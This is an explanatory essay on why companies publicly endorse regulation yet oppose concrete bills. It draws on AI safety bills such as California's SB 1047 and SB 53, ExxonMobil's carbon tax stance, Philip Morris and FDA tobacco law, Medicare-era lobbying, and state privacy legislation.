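# Companies that endorse regulation in principle and oppose each concrete bill

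## What does it mean to support regulation in principle and oppose each bill?

Companies in young or lightly regulated industries often say publicly that their industry needs rules. Many of them then lobby against the bills that would impose rules, arguing that a bill is premature, badly drafted or a matter for another level of government. Critics see this as hypocrisy. The companies usually answer that they want regulation but that the particular bill is bad. This dispute has arisen over American privacy law and, more recently, AI safety laws.

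The best-known version of this charge is in William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). Both had resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On August 22, 2024, they wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's legislative leaders about SB 1047, a bill OpenAI had come out against the day before. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to publish a safety protocol, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for government intervention, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

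Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". They argued that the federal measures OpenAI preferred would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product, and that Congress had shown no will to pass anything stronger. Developers, they said, had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. As for the warning that developers would leave California, they said OpenAI had made a similar one about the European Union's AI Act, and no exodus followed.

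The point about voluntary commitments is probably the most damaging, because a company cannot easily call a duty unworkable after promising to perform it. But a company could sincerely make a promise it can revise and still oppose a duty that a state attorney general can enforce. In Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position".

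### Three conditions

One letter about one bill cannot establish a pattern. A company fits the pattern when three things are true of it together:

- It has made a general endorsement, meaning a public statement that the industry should have regulation, without support for a particular bill.
- It has opposed a series of concrete bills, meaning proposed laws with published text that a legislature can pass or reject.
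- It has made no comparable effort for any bill that could pass.

General endorsements of regulation are easy to find, often in the same document as the opposition to a bill. In its 2024 letter to Newsom on SB 1047, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce affirmed "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI" and, in the same paragraph, called the bill's requirements premature. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research institutions, asked for a veto while supporting "thoughtful AI regulation," which, like the Chamber's phrase, doesn't commit it to any provision.

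A company fits this pattern only if it opposes a series of bills, because any single bill may deserve opposition. California lawmakers tried to introduce 65 bills touching on AI in that session, according to *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (Tong, 2024), and nobody could be expected to favor them all. SB 1047 also had critics whom it would not have regulated. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". OpenAI's conduct shows how judging a company by one bill can mislead. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, signed the letter against SB 1047 on August 21. By August 26, Tong reported, he had also written in support of AB 3211, a California bill that would have required companies to label AI-generated content.

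Effort for other bills is the hardest condition to judge. AB 3211 counts as a bill that could pass, since it had cleared the state Assembly by 62 votes to 0 and then a Senate committee, but it dealt with labels, while SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm. The federal bills that OpenAI (2024) said it had endorsed would, by its own description, give congressional backing to a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen the AI workforce. Support for such bills is little evidence of whether a company would accept a binding safety duty on itself. The effort must also be comparable. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, and a friendly press statement about some other bill would not match that. Whether a bill could pass also depends partly on the industry, since a bill may have no chance precisely because the industry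 is fighting it.

### How a bill moves and how companies act on it

In California, a bill goes first to a committee, which can hold a hearing and change the text before voting. The full chamber votes next; most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The other chamber then repeats the process, including a cost review by its appropriations committee. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree in a "concurrence" vote, as the California Budget Center explains. The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto.

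Most bills never get that far, and many stop without a floor vote. A status report by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) lists an air-quality bill the chamber opposed as having stalled in the state Senate appropriations committee and missed its deadline. Congress has similar steps and more points where a bill can stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2012), majority leaders generally choose which bills the House considers, and the Senate must agree to take up a bill before considering it. A bill that a company opposes can therefore fail without anyone casting a recorded vote against it.

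A bill's text also changes as it moves through the legislature, so a company's position needs a date to show which version it opposed. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). One committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, and lawmakers then narrowed it further "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

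Companies and other groups register their views in position letters, which record support or opposition, sometimes on conditions. ACSA (2010), the Association of California School Administrators, defines more than a dozen positions for its own use, from "sponsor" down to "watch". Four of them matter here:

- Support: the sender backs the bill as it stands. The Assembly committee recorded Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI, as a supporter of SB 53.
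- Support if amended: the sender will back the bill only after changes. Anthropic (2024) took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024.
- Oppose unless amended: the sender will try to defeat the bill until the changes come. CalChamber took this position on SB 53.
- Oppose: the sender wants the bill defeated. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 bears this heading.

The two conditional positions may ask for identical amendments, but if lawmakers refuse, one sender withholds its support and the other opposes the bill. Public records do not always include these conditional positions. According to the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, one committee's analyses noted only letters marked plain "Support" or "Oppose" and left out conditional ones. The committee also required a new letter after any substantial amendment.

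Much of the opposition comes through trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their behalf. The Assembly committee's September 2025 lists for SB 53 name only associations, not individual AI developers, under "Opposition" and "Oppose Unless Amended". An association's members do not necessarily all share its position, and they can move away from it. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, had called AB 3211 "unworkable", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. Lawmakers dropped the notification rules that BSA disliked, and all three companies reportedly came to support the bill.

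A company's objection to a bill may concern preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules; a federal ceiling forbids them to. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the health privacy law HIPAA as an example of a floor and the federal law on cigarette labels as an example of a ceiling. A company that says "We support a federal law" could mean either. Congress can also bar state rules without setting any federal ones. On July 1, 2025 the US Senate struck out a provision of that sort, a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, which Hung (2026) examines in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, argued for a strong federal floor instead. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the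 Center* (2026) describes how the White House again urged Congress in March 2026 to replace the "patchwork" of differing state laws that one company must obey at the same time. Preemption also weakens one argument for delaying state laws. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that California need not wait for Congress, because Congress could displace the state's law later.

A private right of action lets individuals, not just officials, sue a company that breaks the law. AB 412, a California bill on generative AI, would let rights owners sue. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the bill's author agreed to a 30-day "right to cure", a period in which the company can fix a violation before the owner files suit. Industry associations, including TechNet, opposed the bill. By contrast, the attorney general would enforce SB 53 through civil penalties, according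 to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Four explanations

A company can meet all three conditions for different reasons. Its stated objection is the reason it gives for opposing a bill. The objection is in good faith if it explains the opposition, so that meeting it would end or soften the opposition. It is a pretext if the opposition would continue anyway.

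Saunders and Kokotajlo alleged pretext. If a company's objections are pretexts, it will find a new objection whenever lawmakers remove an old one. CalChamber's record looks a little like this. In a heading of its *Floor Alert* (2024), CalChamber complained that SB 1047 was "not limited to large developers". A year later, it and two other associations complained that SB 53 covered large developers and let small ones with dangerous models escape. In its defense, CalChamber had also warned in 2024 that cheaper models could cause critical harm, and the 2025 letter quoted the governor's expert working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. The opposing complaints are grounds for suspicion but not proof of pretext.

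A company may instead be bargaining for better terms. Anthropic's July 2024 letter is a clear example. The company did not support SB 1047 as written. It asked lawmakers to delete a proposed state agency, limit most enforcement to cases where harm had occurred, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It said it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made". Wiener accepted several of the changes, and Anthropic then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Such an objection counts as good faith under the definition above, even if the company exaggerated it to get a better deal. The deal may still be worse for the public. Critics said the amendments weakened SB 1047, ITPro reported, and Saunders and Kokotajlo themselves disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests.

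A company may also contain groups that disagree. An executive or a safety researcher may call for rules while a policy team with other priorities decides how to respond to a bill. Kokotajlo described something similar in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), saying that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. In October 2025 Encode, a small nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). These episodes are evidence of friction inside OpenAI, but they don't show who decided its position on a bill, and Kokotajlo, who resigned in protest, is not a neutral witness. If this explanation is right, the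 general endorsement may have been sincere without ever binding the people who write the position letters.

Finally, the companies may sincerely support regulation and the bills may be poor. Goldman reports that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the fear that AI threatens humanity was overblown and likely to lead to laws that punish developers instead of addressing particular uses. LeCun worked for Meta, but the Democrats on the House Science Committee, who were also critics, were outside the industry. An objection is more likely to be sound if outsiders share it, but their agreement does not show that it is the company's reason for opposing a bill, since a company with other motives would also choose the best argument available. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 cites several of the bill's critics in Congress.

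One company can fit different explanations on different bills. OpenAI supported AB 3211 after amendments that its trade association had wanted, which resembles bargaining. Its letter on SB 1047 offered no such trade. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* conceded that any given regulation can be bad, but noted that OpenAI had not said it would support the bill if lawmakers fixed what it criticized. That omission is consistent with either a pretext or a sincere belief that frontier models are a federal matter, since no amendment could make a California bill federal. Only the company's conduct on a federal bill with binding duties could distinguish between these explanations.

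## Why would a company ask for rules and then fight them?

A company can gain from asking for regulation even when it would prefer none, because the request may change which law passes. Suppose a state is considering a strict law that would cost a company 100, and Congress might pass a weak law that would cost it 20. The federal law would bar states from setting stricter rules, so the company would have to follow at most one of the two. The company can oppose all rules, or it can call for a federal law and argue that the state should wait.

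| What the company says | Chance of strict state law | Chance of weak federal law | Chance of no law | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No rules" | 40% | 5% | 55% | 41 |
| "We need a federal law" | 25% | 10% | 65% | 27 |

Multiplying each law's cost by its probability and adding the results gives an expected cost of 41 if the company says "no rules" (0.40 × 100 + 0.05 × 20) and 27 if it calls for a federal law (0.25 × 100 + 0.10 × 20). A company that would prefer no law therefore still saves 14 by calling for a federal one, and the call also makes it more likely that no law passes. A company that sincerely wanted federal rules would make the same call, so the call alone is little evidence of whether a company is sincere.

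The example assumes that the call cuts the strict law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points. One company's statement probably does much less, but the company still gains if the cut is more than one point, because raising the weak law's chance from 5% to 10% adds only 1 to its expected costs.

In the example, if the state bill dies, calling for a federal law no longer protects the company from anything and raises its expected cost from 1 to 2. A company that dislikes all rules should then lose interest in the federal law, while one that wants the law should keep asking for it.

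### What the company can gain

Replacing a strict law with a weak one works best when the weak law is a ceiling, meaning that it bars stricter rules. Otherwise the company might have to obey both. The tobacco industry got such a ceiling in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, when calls to restrict cigarette marketing were growing at every level of government. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs but also barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that the companies won in the long run, partly because the labels gave them a defense in court. All three are critics of the industry, but the law clearly blocked local rules, and Congress did not repeal that restriction until 2009. Industry-written state privacy bills can serve the same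 purpose within a single state.

A company can benefit from calling for a weak law even if the law never passes. In the invented example, the company ends up with no law 65% of the time after calling for one. A company that opposes all regulation therefore benefits from asking the legislature least likely to act, and it never has to say that it opposes regulation. The failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have had the same result directly. Still, a company that sells one product in fifty states has ordinary reasons to want a single rule.

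Delaying a law also saves money. If the strict law's cost of 100 is spread over ten years at 10 a year, a two-year delay saves 20, as much as the weak law would cost in total. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) describes an attempt to hold off a larger law by supporting a smaller one. By 1960, opponents of Medicare, the proposed federal health insurance for people over 65, could see that Congress was growing more liberal and would eventually pass some version of it. The American Medical Association and business groups therefore backed Kerr-Mills, a modest state-based program for the poor, hoping to reduce demand for the bigger one. Medicare became law five years later, but it is hard to attribute the delay to Kerr-Mills because, by Broockman's account, President Kennedy never had the votes in Congress.

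A general endorsement can also win public trust, and it places no new obligations on the company unless a bill passes. The best-documented case is Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, because millions of pages of tobacco industry documents are now public. Glantz and colleagues describe Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan that the company began in 1996 to restore its reputation as a responsible company and so protect its political influence, recruitment and customer base. Regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also promised to improve the image of cigarettes. The company's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). A constructive reputation may also give a company access to lawmakers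 while they draft a bill. Broockman lists trading support for access among the common reasons for misstating a preference.

Rules may also hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a firm needs lawyers, audits and reporting systems whatever its size. If these cost $10 million a year (another invented figure), that is 1% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 20% for a firm with $50 million. Vipra and Korinek (2023) apply this argument to AI in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They note that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation, and warn that such rules could entrench those companies whatever the executives intended.

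In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) writes that dominant technology companies often propose standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with other designs or fewer resources will struggle to comply. Dickinson is skeptical of technology-specific laws, but he does not accuse the companies of bad faith. He considers it natural for businesses to press for laws that fit their business models, and for lawmakers who lack technical knowledge to listen to them.

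There is decent evidence of this effect in older industries. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation*, a study of oil companies' support for carbon pricing, cites research from the 1980s finding that US environmental and workplace safety rules favored large firms over small ones. But the argument explains a company's support for rules better than its opposition. A large company that wants to burden small rivals should welcome a strict bill that covers everyone. It would not gain that advantage from a bill like SB 53, which has a revenue threshold for large developers. The argument could explain why a large company endorses rules for the whole industry and then opposes a bill aimed mainly at large companies.

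Finally, executives who disagree about regulation can all accept a general endorsement, which lets the company put off the argument until there is a specific bill. Companies seldom publish such disagreements, so direct evidence is scarce, but the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a US trade association, left a record of a similar split over Medicare. In early 1965, its leaders were backing a compromise while its own poll found members nearly unanimous against Medicare in any form.

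### How business groups came to praise Medicare

Broockman studied the Medicare fight because scholars disagree about what business wanted from it. Business groups have often endorsed a social program just before it passes, and some scholars infer that business support drives such programs. But a statement of support may express a real wish, or it may be the reluctant acceptance of a group that expects to lose. Political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson had already pointed out this difficulty in *Business Power and Social Policy*, where they called it the "problem of preferences".

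Broockman compares what the same group says before and after its political position changes. The November 1964 election is an unusually clear dividing point. Medicare could not get through the House before the Democratic landslide, but afterward almost everyone in Washington expected it to pass.

The groups abruptly changed what they said. In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine", because more than 90 percent of the elderly already had some health protection. In May 1965 he told Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for care, and argued that higher cash benefits were the best answer. As late as September 1964, NAM was ordering its field staff to mobilize "MAXIMUM COMMUNICATION" to Congress against any Medicare provision. On November 24 it told a meeting of business leaders that only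 two members of the House committee in charge of the bill would dependably oppose the bill. NAM then urged its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman. According to its records, it reasoned that members could "at least" argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable.

A company's preference for one bill over another can be mistaken for support for reform. In February 1965, a NAM official wrote to Byrnes listing five features of his plan that industry could strongly support. The political scientist Peter Swenson read the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted in favor of reform. Broockman points out that in all five cases the official was comparing the Byrnes plan with the administration's plan, not with having no program.

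The strategy backfired. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, unexpectedly combined the administration's bill with its opponents' alternatives. The Byrnes plan, which NAM had backed as a substitute for Medicare, became Part B of Medicare. The invented example leaves out the risk that a company that proposes a weak law may get it in addition to the strict one.

*Misrepresented Interests*, Swenson's reply, argues that the official positions of national business organizations are poor evidence of what businesses thought, and that scholars have wrongly discounted business support for moderate reforms. Broockman had conceded that NAM and the Chamber might not speak for all businesses, though NAM's poll of its members supports his reading. Swenson's objection matters more for claims about business as a whole than for Broockman's narrower finding that NAM and the Chamber spoke well of reforms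 they would rather have done without.

Public opposition can also mislead, because a group may oppose a bill to bargain for a better one even though it already prefers the bill to the status quo. Broockman gives the example of liberal Democrats who threatened to vote against the 2010 Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance option.

### When companies oppose, support or hedge

Meckling's *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) gives a more general account, drawn from environmental politics. It predicts a leading company's strategy from whether a policy would leave the company better or worse off and how much pressure for regulation the company perceives.

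| | Low pressure for regulation | High pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy would hurt the company | Oppose | Hedge |
| Policy would benefit the company | Stay out | Support |

A company hedges when it proposes a cheaper measure to ward off a costlier one, as in the invented example. In Meckling's model, the same company would go back to plain opposition if the pressure fell.

Meckling's own case is the European Union's emissions trading scheme, under which companies buy and sell permits to emit greenhouse gases. The oil industry's history, as *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* recounts it, fits the model well. After governments adopted the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997, BP and Shell could no longer expect to prevent regulation in Europe, so they began lobbying for emissions trading, which looked cheaper than taxes or direct limits. ExxonMobil and Chevron had a realistic chance of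 stopping the treaty in Congress and kept fighting. Around 2008, after the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases, ConocoPhillips joined BP and Shell in lobbying for a federal trading program.

The model's weak point is that it depends on how much pressure the company perceives, which outsiders can rarely observe. Outsiders can also easily infer that pressure from the company's behavior and then use it to explain the same behavior.

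*Who Opposes Climate Regulation?* (Genovese and Tvinnereim, 2018) argues that company support for the European scheme may rise in its early phase and that opposition may emerge as it becomes stricter. *Breaking Ranks* adds that other businesses can push a company into "strategic opposition" to an environmental policy. Companies in the same industry may also disagree. *Enemy of My Enemy* contrasts the aluminum producer Alcoa, which had long advocated effective climate policy, with its competitor Noranda, which threatened to move to Mexico if the 2009 US cap-and-trade bill became law.

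### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

In January 2009, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax. Barack Obama, who was about to take office, was planning a cap-and-trade system, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. According to *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, Tillerson explicitly presented the tax as an alternative to that system. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, he said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". Exxon would have behaved this way if it had endorsed the tax mainly to fend off cap-and-trade.

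ExxonMobil's next actions fit this explanation less well. In 2017, while the Trump administration was rolling back climate rules, the company helped found the Climate Leadership Council, which promoted a US carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. It later gave $1 million to the campaign for the tax and, in May 2019, joined other large companies in lobbying Congress for one. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* finds no compelling evidence that the oil companies were feigning support at that time to avoid something worse. It argues instead that they expected to profit, because a moderate carbon price would move customers from coal to natural gas, which the companies sell.

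That argument rests on company statements, production figures and interviews with three managers at one oil company. It is plausible, but the council's plan would also have protected companies. The tax would have replaced all federal regulation of carbon from stationary sources such as power plants, and until 2019 the plan included a waiver that would have shielded companies from lawsuits over past emissions.

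In May 2021, Unearthed's reporters posed as recruitment consultants and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, who had been a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist since 2014 (House Oversight Committee, 2021). McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that endorsing a carbon tax "gives us a talking point" when people ask what ExxonMobil is for. Asked whether the company was calculating that the tax would never happen, he agreed and called the position "an effective advocacy tool". The reporter then asked whether it made harsher climate rules easier to oppose. McCoy nodded, but then complained about regulators restricting the industry one step at a time.

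ExxonMobil disowned the remarks on the day they appeared. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reported that Darren Woods, Tillerson's successor, said they "in no way represent the company's position" and that the two lobbyists Unearthed had recorded had no part in developing its policies. McCoy apologized and also said the statements did not represent the company's positions. Two days later, according to Axios' *Exxon boss tries to make amends for covert lobbyist tapes* (2021), Woods issued another statement repeating that ExxonMobil backed a carbon tax and saying the company was discussing other ways to put a "uniform, predictable cost on carbon".

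The recording warrants caution. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the unedited video and a full transcript, arguing that people should see the whole interview before judging it. McCoy may also have wanted to sound shrewd to a supposed recruiter. He also said on the tape, "Put forth a bill and we'll show you that we'll support that bill", which supports the company's account.

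McCoy's two claims are compatible. ExxonMobil could have been willing to back a carbon tax bill while confident that no such bill would come, in which case the endorsement was sincere but carried little risk. The recording is good evidence that a senior lobbyist thought the tax was useful and had no chance of passing. It is much weaker evidence of why the executives adopted the position, especially if, as Woods said, McCoy had no part in that decision.

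### Philip Morris's tobacco law

Philip Morris does not fit the pattern on the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, because it supported a concrete bill that could pass. The act gave the FDA authority over the making, marketing and sale of tobacco products. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007) traces the bill to months of negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. Both sides supported the result. Similar legislation passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), and Congress passed the act in June 2009.

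Philip Morris said it supported the bill because it would remove uncertainty about regulation, Investor's Business Daily reported. A lawyer for Altria, its parent company, said that supporting the legislation would also strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. In the same article, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, a rival, called the legislation the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed "in decades".

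The rivals' complaint has some merit. Philip Morris had about 51% of the US market and its nearest competitor about 28%, and limits on advertising and new products make it harder for a smaller company to catch up. The act required approval for new products but exempted those already on sale on February 15, 2007. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris, because any law tends to preserve the status quo, in which Philip Morris led the market. The act also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to cut nicotine to zero.

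But the act imposed burdens on Philip Morris too. It required large graphic warnings, banned many flavorings, charged the companies fees to pay for their regulation, and restored some of the power over advertising that states and cities had lost in 1965. In its letter endorsing the bill, Altria repeated its reservations about some of the limits on what manufacturers could say. A company that only wanted a talking point would have had no reason to accept these burdens. Altria's support shows that it preferred this bill to the alternatives it expected, but not whether the bill was good for public health.

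Philip Morris backed one bill but still opposed other regulation. When Massachusetts proposed making tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked against the proposal through trade associations and other businesses, as *Hiding in the Shadows* documents. The company wanted the opposition to look local and broad-based.

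## How did technology companies act on privacy bills after asking for a privacy law?

The United States has no comprehensive national law on what companies may do with personal data. Technology companies have been asking Congress for one since at least 2018, while lobbying on privacy bills in dozens of states. Privacy law is therefore a good test of whether companies that call for rules oppose every concrete bill. Mostly, they fought the strict bills rather than every bill, and from about 2019 some also helped write lenient ones.

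### A ballot measure in California

Californians can enact a law by popular vote if enough of them sign a petition. In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, used this route to propose a privacy law for the November 2018 ballot. The law would have let people find out what data a business had collected about them and tell the business not to sell it. It would also have barred businesses from penalizing anyone who opted out, and let consumers sue over violations. Mactaggart supplied $3 million of the $3.05 million the campaign raised, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*.

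The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored a committee to defeat the measure. By late June 2018 the committee had raised $2.15 million, nearly all of it from these donors:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Verizon | $200,000 each |
| Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, California New Car Dealers Association | $200,000 each |
| Amazon, Microsoft | $195,000 each |
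| Uber, Cox Communications, Data & Marketing Association, Interactive Advertising Bureau | $50,000 each |

At that point the companies had spent less than one real estate developer had. But a full campaign could have cost well over $100 million, according to experts cited in The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California’s Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018). California also requires campaign advertisements to list their largest donors, and companies such as Google and Amazon were nervous about being named in advertisements attacking privacy rights.

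Facebook gave its $200,000 in February and announced on April 11 that it would give no more. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was testifying before Congress that day, after news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook ended only its funding. KQED's *Facebook Says It Won't Put More Money Into Fighting California Privacy Measure* reported that the company told the measure's backers it still considered the initiative "flawed" and hoped the legislature would find a solution. The trade publication MediaPost reported that Verizon also dropped out after contributing. In June, The Intercept obtained emails from the business coalition against the measure and found a Facebook policy executive still on the mailing list. It also reported that Facebook's lobbyist had joined the coalition's strategy calls that week.

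By then the coalition was also targeting a compromise bill, AB 375, which lawmakers had promised to pass if Mactaggart withdrew the ballot measure by the June 28 deadline. Andrea Deveau, a lobbyist for TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Facebook, collected the industry's complaints about the bill. She listed requests for a new definition of personal information, tighter conditions on consumer lawsuits, and the removal of a rule requiring an opt-out button on company homepages. She also told the other lobbyists to assume they would have to fight the ballot measure and to find out how much their clients would pay.

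AB 375 was weaker than the ballot measure in most respects. It removed most of the consumer's right to sue and left enforcement largely to the state attorney general. Businesses got 30 days to fix a violation before facing a fine. They could also charge consumers different prices if the difference reflected the value of each consumer's data. But the bill let consumers have their data deleted, which the ballot measure did not.

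Sarah Boot, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce, told a Senate committee, "Although AB 375 is deeply flawed, the privacy initiative is even worse." TechNet and two other technology associations agreed with her. Facebook was more supportive, saying that "while not perfect, we support AB375". Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, Governor Jerry Brown signed it on June 28, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative the same day. The new law took its name, the California Consumer Privacy Act, from his campaign.

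The companies were hedging in Meckling's sense, accepting a cheaper law because a costlier one was close. Boot also argued, on grounds other than cost, that the legislature would be almost unable to amend a law passed by voters. That's a fair objection to making privacy law by ballot, although it would have appealed most to companies that expected to ask for amendments. The compromise was genuine, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had planned to campaign for the ballot measure, endorsed it too.

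### What the companies told Congress

Three months later, on September 26, 2018, AT&T, Amazon, Google, Twitter, Apple and the cable company Charter testified before the US Senate. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), Senator Jerry Moran asked whether each company would support a federal law that preempted inconsistent state privacy laws, and all six said yes. Leonard Cali of AT&T added that a federal law would help little if it became "the 51st layering on top of 50 state rules". Twitter's witness said that regulation burdened a company with about 3,300 employees more than its larger rivals. Only Apple's witness, Bud Tribble, attached a real condition, that the federal standard be high enough to protect consumers.

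The companies' answers changed when Senator Brian Schatz asked about enforcement. He asked whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, should have the power to write new privacy rules. All six companies gave what Schatz accepted as a "qualified yes". He then asked whether the FTC should be able to fine a company for a first violation, which it generally could not do without the company's agreement. AT&T gave a "qualified no", Amazon would not rule it out, Google pointed to fines in existing settlements, and Apple said it would consider the idea.

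Five of the witnesses endorsed preemption without having seen a preemption clause or asking how strong the federal law would be. A lawyer who has not seen a bill has good reason to qualify an answer about fines, but these witnesses did not apply the same caution to preemption. Schatz called preemption the companies' "Holy Grail" and warned them that the Senate would not find 60 votes to replace a progressive California law with a weaker federal one.

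At the same hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that Facebook and Twitter supported her bill to require disclosures on online political advertisements, but that Google had declined to. Google's witness, Keith Enright, replied, "We do support the goals of your bill", without endorsing the bill itself. He also said that political advertising was outside his area, so he may have lacked the authority to say more.

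Six months later, Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, called for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (a user's ability to move data between services). On privacy, he agreed with calls for laws in line with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and he asked for sanctions on companies "such as Facebook" when they make mistakes. He named no American bill, but the GDPR is a law with published text, so his endorsement committed Facebook to more than most such statements do. He also wanted a common framework instead of rules that vary by country and state, which became the central issue in later fights over federal bills.

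### From opposing state bills to writing them

Congress did not pass a privacy law, and more states began to consider their own. Justin Brookman, who works on technology policy at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, said in The Register's *Big Tech loves talking up privacy* that most technology companies at first lobbied against privacy laws of any kind. By his account, as pressure grew, some decided they would accept a national law that was "pretty flimsy". When California and other states acted, the companies argued that states should not legislate at all, and when that failed they promoted state bills of their own. Brookman has lobbied against the companies for years, but state records and the bills' sponsors support much of his account.

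In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald traces the model for these bills to a 2019 bill in Washington State. Fitzgerald is deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy rights. Local privacy groups fought the Washington bill, partly because of reports that Microsoft had played a large role in drafting it, and it failed several years in a row. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Register that states drafting privacy bills had been copying California's law around 2020 but then switched to the Washington text. She saw some merit in the Washington text because it made companies assess the effects of their own data use instead of leaving everything to the consumer.

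Virginia passed a bill on this model in 2021 and became the second state with a consumer privacy law. *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that the bill's chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. The news site Protocol had already reported that Amazon wrote it with input from Microsoft. Under the law, consumers could opt out of some uses of their data but could not sue. A later scorecard by EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, gave the law an F.

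Marsden conceded that some people found it self-serving for companies to write the law that would govern them, but said "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". He thought privacy advocates had been "asleep at the switch". The advocates told Feathers and Ng that they lacked the staff to fight in so many states at once. Both accounts could be true. Lawmakers with small staffs depend on whoever supplies a usable draft, and companies can afford to supply one everywhere.

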